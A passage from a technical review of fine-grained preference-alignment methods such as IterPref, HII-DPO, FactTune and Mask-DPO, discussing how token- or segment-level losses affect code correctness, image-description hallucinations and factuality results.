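Program code is another clean case because a short error can make an otherwise correct program fail. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that most tokens are identical in a working program and its faulty counterpart. Its method, IterPref, penalises only the tokens in the rejected program that caused the fault. But every token of the chosen program stays in the loss, so the gradients of the shared code no longer cancel, and the model also learns to imitate code that did not affect the label. An improvement could come from the narrower penalty or from this added imitation. Training with a mask on both programs would help to separate the two effects.

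Research on image descriptions has tried several ways to isolate a false statement. *RLHF-V* gives extra weight to corrected passages, while *HII-DPO* (2026) narrows each pair to the sentences that contain the error. In *HII-DPO*, the model being trained writes both responses, and an object detector checks whether the things they mention are in the image. A detector could also count false objects in new descriptions, which is the free-generation test. That test should use a different detector, because the original one would miss the same errors it missed when labelling the training pairs.

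*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) uses no pairs. It divides each description into preferred, dispreferred and neutral segments, ignores the neutral ones, and applies a DPO-style loss to each of the others separately. In the car example, this would give the hedge its own loss, and greater friendliness elsewhere in the answer would not change that loss's gradient factor, σ(−m). With β at 0.1, six words that each start at probability 0.02 can add at most 2.35 to the margin m, so the factor could never fall below 0.087.

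### Other successes of plain DPO

Gu and colleagues also tested FactTune, an earlier method that applies plain DPO to pairs ranked by factual accuracy. On biographies, which were outside the training data, the original model's answers averaged 16.8 correct facts and 31.6 incorrect ones. FactTune reduced the incorrect facts to 24.0 and the correct ones to 15.9. Mask-DPO reduced the incorrect facts further, to 15.2, but left only 12.2 correct ones. The final accuracies were close, at 38.0% for FactTune and 39.4% for Mask-DPO. A developer who wants fewer errors without losing information might prefer FactTune's result. However, FactTune had an advantage in this test because its training pairs were built with FactScore, which also graded the biographies.

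Microsoft's single-token pairs for Phi-4 are another success, because the loss was ordinary DPO and only the data had changed.

In the experiments by Fodeh and colleagues, plain DPO did best on PV-Miner with Qwen2.5 14B, where it raised the score on codes by 3.4 points and on sub-codes by 3.8, to 74.9. DPO-Positive, TDPO and TI-DPO improved this model by nearly the same amounts, so the choice of loss hardly mattered. The model's starting point more likely explains the gains. After fine-tuning alone, it scored 71.1 on sub-codes, below the 7-billion-parameter version's 73.5, which suggests that it had more left to learn.
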